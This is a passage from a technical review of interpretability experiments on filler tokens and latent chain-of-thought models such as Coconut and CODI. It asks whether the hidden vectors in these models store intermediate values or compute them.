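With 12 strings of three digits, a four-layer transformer scored 66% without dots, which is close to guessing, and 100% with them. With six strings, it could learn the task with or without dots. Pfau and colleagues then froze the model and retrained only its last attention layer with access to some of the dots. Accuracy rose as more dots became available, so the activations at the dots contained the results of useful computation even though the dots meant nothing.

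To learn this method, the models needed training examples with written reasoning that listed the pair sums, each of which could be worked out independently. Training on dots alone gave no improvement, and training on written reasoning whose later steps depended on earlier ones gave none in eight of nine runs.

In theory, a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens is also limited to TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates can solve. Composing a long chain of permutations is thought to lie outside this class. Written reasoning can get past this limit if its length grows with the problem. Six vectors can't, because their number is fixed, though they do allow a longer chain than filler tokens would.

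Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens, but some newer models have benefited. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) added dots between the question and the answer for two large open models, without training them to use the dots. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%.

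The logit lens showed the intermediate values of the equations spread across the dots, appearing in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately. The limit on depth predicts this, since the dots provide more room for a chain that already fits into one pass. When the model wrote out its reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

The dots' activations also affected the answer. Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the dots with those from another problem, which moved that problem's answer from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking. The model gave that answer in 6% of cases. A position can therefore store a value even when its token has no content, so the "extra room" and "storage" explanations are compatible.

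### Two steps and six vectors

To find out what CODI's vectors do, Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task with known intermediate values. In the two-step version, the model reads three numbers and has to compute

s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1 (mod 50)
s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For 4, 17 and 3, the first line gives 69, and subtracting 50 leaves 19. The second line gives 58, and subtracting 50 again leaves the answer, 8. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer on this task with the CODI method. The model has six latent positions between a start marker and an end marker, followed by an answer marker.

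Linear probes could read s₂ at all six latent positions, and also at the start marker, after the second layer. The network therefore seems to compute s₂ during its ordinary pass over the question, so the first vector it feeds back already contains the value.

In the patching experiments, Liang and Pan corrupted one input number by doubling it (mod 50), then restored activations from the original run, one layer and position at a time. They tested the encoder positions (the input numbers and the start marker), the six latent positions, and the decoder positions (the end and answer markers). When x₂ was corrupted, restoring the start marker after the second layer repaired every answer. Restoring the first latent position repaired about 80%, and restoring the second repaired about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring later latent positions repaired none. When x₃ was corrupted, restoring latent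 positions didn't help, but restoring the answer marker after the second layer repaired every answer. So x₃ goes directly to the answer marker, where the network combines it with s₂.

Two more experiments tested how s₂ gets there. In one, they blocked the answer marker from reading the start marker, the latent positions and the end marker, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 3.8%, and then reopened one connection at a time. In the other, they replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt that had the same x₃ but a different s₂:

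| Position | Accuracy if the answer marker can read only this one | Swaps that produced the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent 3 | 94% | Not given (about half of the answers changed) |
| Latent 4 | 80% | Not given |
| Latent 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | 0% |

The start marker affects the answer through the vectors that follow it, since the answer marker gets almost nothing directly from the start marker. Either the third or the fourth position is enough to answer most questions, even though both look useless in the patching experiment. They probably hold further copies of s₂. If a patch corrects only a late copy, the answer marker can still read the wrong value from the earlier ones.

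On this task, the six positions mostly store a value. The network computes the first step before it feeds any vector back in, and the second after it feeds in the last one. The swaps alone don't quite prove this, because the two prompts share x₃, so a vector holding the donor's finished answer would give the same result as one holding its s₂. But a finished answer depends on x₃, so if the latent positions held one, restoring them should have repaired errors in x₃, and it never did.

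### Longer chains

A three-step problem has two intermediate values, s₂ and s₃. In most of Liang and Pan's training runs, s₂ became readable early in the latent phase and s₃ near the end marker. The patching results were consistent with this, as errors in x₁ or x₂ were easiest to repair at the early latent positions, errors in x₃ at the end marker, and errors in x₄ at the answer marker. Here the network does appear to take a step during or just after the latent phase. In the remaining runs, only s₃ was readable.

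With four or more steps, only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could still be read reliably, and the final input again went directly to the answer marker. Liang and Pan found the same partial route with 31 steps, and varying the number of vectors from 1 to 20 did not reliably lengthen it. Twenty vectors allow a path of 63 layers in a three-layer model, so the model had depth that it did not learn to use.

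The partial route can work because some steps erase information. Multiplying by 10 (mod 50) leaves only five possible results, so most of what happened earlier no longer matters. With a prime modulus such as 41, every step is reversible and the answer depends on the whole history. The last intermediate value then disappeared from the vectors, and accuracy collapsed. These are the scores averaged over sequences of up to 32 numbers:

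| Modulus | Direct answer | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5% | 9% | 100% |
| 46 | 6% | 17% | 94% |
| 48 | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| 50 | 26% | 44% | 100% |

The score for 46 is low even though 46 isn't prime. About half of its multipliers are reversible, and nearly all the others merge values only in pairs, so little information is lost. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, some reversible and some not.

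CODI scores low with the default modulus of 50 and often fails on long sequences, so the partial route partly describes how the model fails. The results come from very small models trained on one artificial kind of problem, so they don't show that larger latent reasoning models have the same limit.

### Removing the vectors

A simpler experiment is to skip the latent phase and see whether the answers change. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this with models based on GPT-2 small. The graph task gives a set of statements such as "every cat is a mammal" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The "pause" model has the same staged training as Coconut but uses learned tokens with no feedback:

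| Model | Graph task | Without vectors | Arithmetic | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, the vectors hardly matter after training. Hao and colleagues had proposed that Coconut uses them for a breadth-first search, exploring several paths at once before settling on one. Their evidence was that the probabilities are first spread over several candidate categories and later concentrate on the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern with pause tokens, so it doesn't depend on feeding hidden vectors back into the model.

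In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) also found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any vectors on two logic tasks. Yet in their version of the graph task, Coconut scored 98% and a model trained to answer directly scored 76%. The staged training may have taught Coconut to solve these problems in a single pass. Another possibility is that the model searches when it has the vectors and uses another method when it doesn't.

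On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut's nine-point lead over pause tokens suggests that feedback itself helps, and both Coconut and CODI lose a lot of accuracy without their vectors. Some of Coconut's loss may come from the unfamiliar format, since its final stage of training always includes the full set of vectors. The model trained on mixed stages improved without them, perhaps because it had also learned to write out its reasoning when it has no vectors.

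Removing one vector at a time has a smaller effect. Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) set single vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI and let the later ones recompute. This changed roughly 10% to 20% of arithmetic answers in several of the models, and mostly under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. The effect was often largest for a vector in the middle. Changes to a vector also tended to skip its neighbours and affect later vectors, whereas in written reasoning each step mainly affected the next. If several vectors hold copies of a value, as in Liang and Pan's model, zeroing one would understate how much the model depends on that value.

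### Replacing the vectors

A model can depend on a hidden vector without using its content. *CALR* (2026) tested Render-of-Thought, whose accuracy was 0.43 with its own vectors. Removing or randomising them lowered accuracy to 0.01, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem gave 0.42, and replacing them with a constant gave 0.43. The model needs something familiar in those positions, but not information about the problem it is solving. Removing the vectors, without the other tests, could have suggested that the model reasons in them.

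Models that reason about images give similar results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four such models and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy when its latent vectors were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative vector. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), giving the model Monet the same vector at every latent position and for every problem made little difference. These models' answers seem not to depend on the vectors for either storage or computation.

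The arithmetic models don't fit this description. Aswal and colleagues took all the vectors that Coconut and CODI produced on one problem and patched them into a run on another problem with a different answer. On arithmetic, this restored the first problem's output better than patching any of the other positions they tested, but on the graph task it had no effect. The arithmetic vectors therefore carry information about the particular problem.

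### Separating storage from computation

That information often includes the expected intermediate values. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to look for complete solutions in the vectors, allowing numbers from the question to fill gaps. For correctly answered arithmetic problems, they found a complete solution in 93% of cases for Coconut and 71% for CODI, compared with at most 7% for solutions to other problems. But being able to read a value from a vector doesn't show which position computed it.

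*Scratchpad Thinking*, a case study of CODI, proposes that the vectors at even-numbered steps store numbers and those at odd-numbered steps operate on them. Its evidence comes from probes, patching and other interventions. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in what the logit lens could read, but it also appeared in a model trained only on written reasoning. The alternation in readability is therefore weak evidence for a split between storage and computation that is specific to CODI.

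A crossed donor would give a more direct answer. Take Liang and Pan's three-step task, with 4, 17, 3 and 2 as the base prompt and 5, 6, 7 and 4 as the donor. The intermediate values are 19 and 8 in the base run and 31 and 18 in the donor run. Suppose that a researcher moves the donor's vector at one latent position into the base run, along with any copies of the same value at other positions:

| What the donor's vector supplies | Answer in the base run |
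|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the problem | 17 |
| The first intermediate value, 31 | 39 |
| The second intermediate value, 18 | 37 |
| The finished answer | 23 |

In the second row, the base run still has to apply its own 3 and 2. This gives 31 × 3 + 1 = 94, which is 44 modulo 50, and then 44 × 2 + 1 = 89, which is 39. In the third row, only the last step remains.

The researcher would then compare the vector that enters a latent position with the one that leaves it. If both lead to 39, the position only stores that value. If the incoming vector leads to 39 and the outgoing one to 37, the value has changed there. The position might still have fetched a result computed elsewhere, so the researcher would also have to change only the incoming value and check that the outgoing one changes to match.

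Nobody seems to have run this complete test. Liang and Pan's swaps and Brauer and colleagues' transplants between matched problems both kept the last input the same, so they can't distinguish a stored intermediate value from a stored final answer. Other patching experiments on CODI have come closer to testing storage. In one, a single vector was replaced with an average of vectors from problems with a different intermediate value. The model then gave the answer that fits the new value more often than it did with a random vector. This is evidence that the vector holds the value, but the network could have computed it at that position, at an earlier one, or while reading the question.
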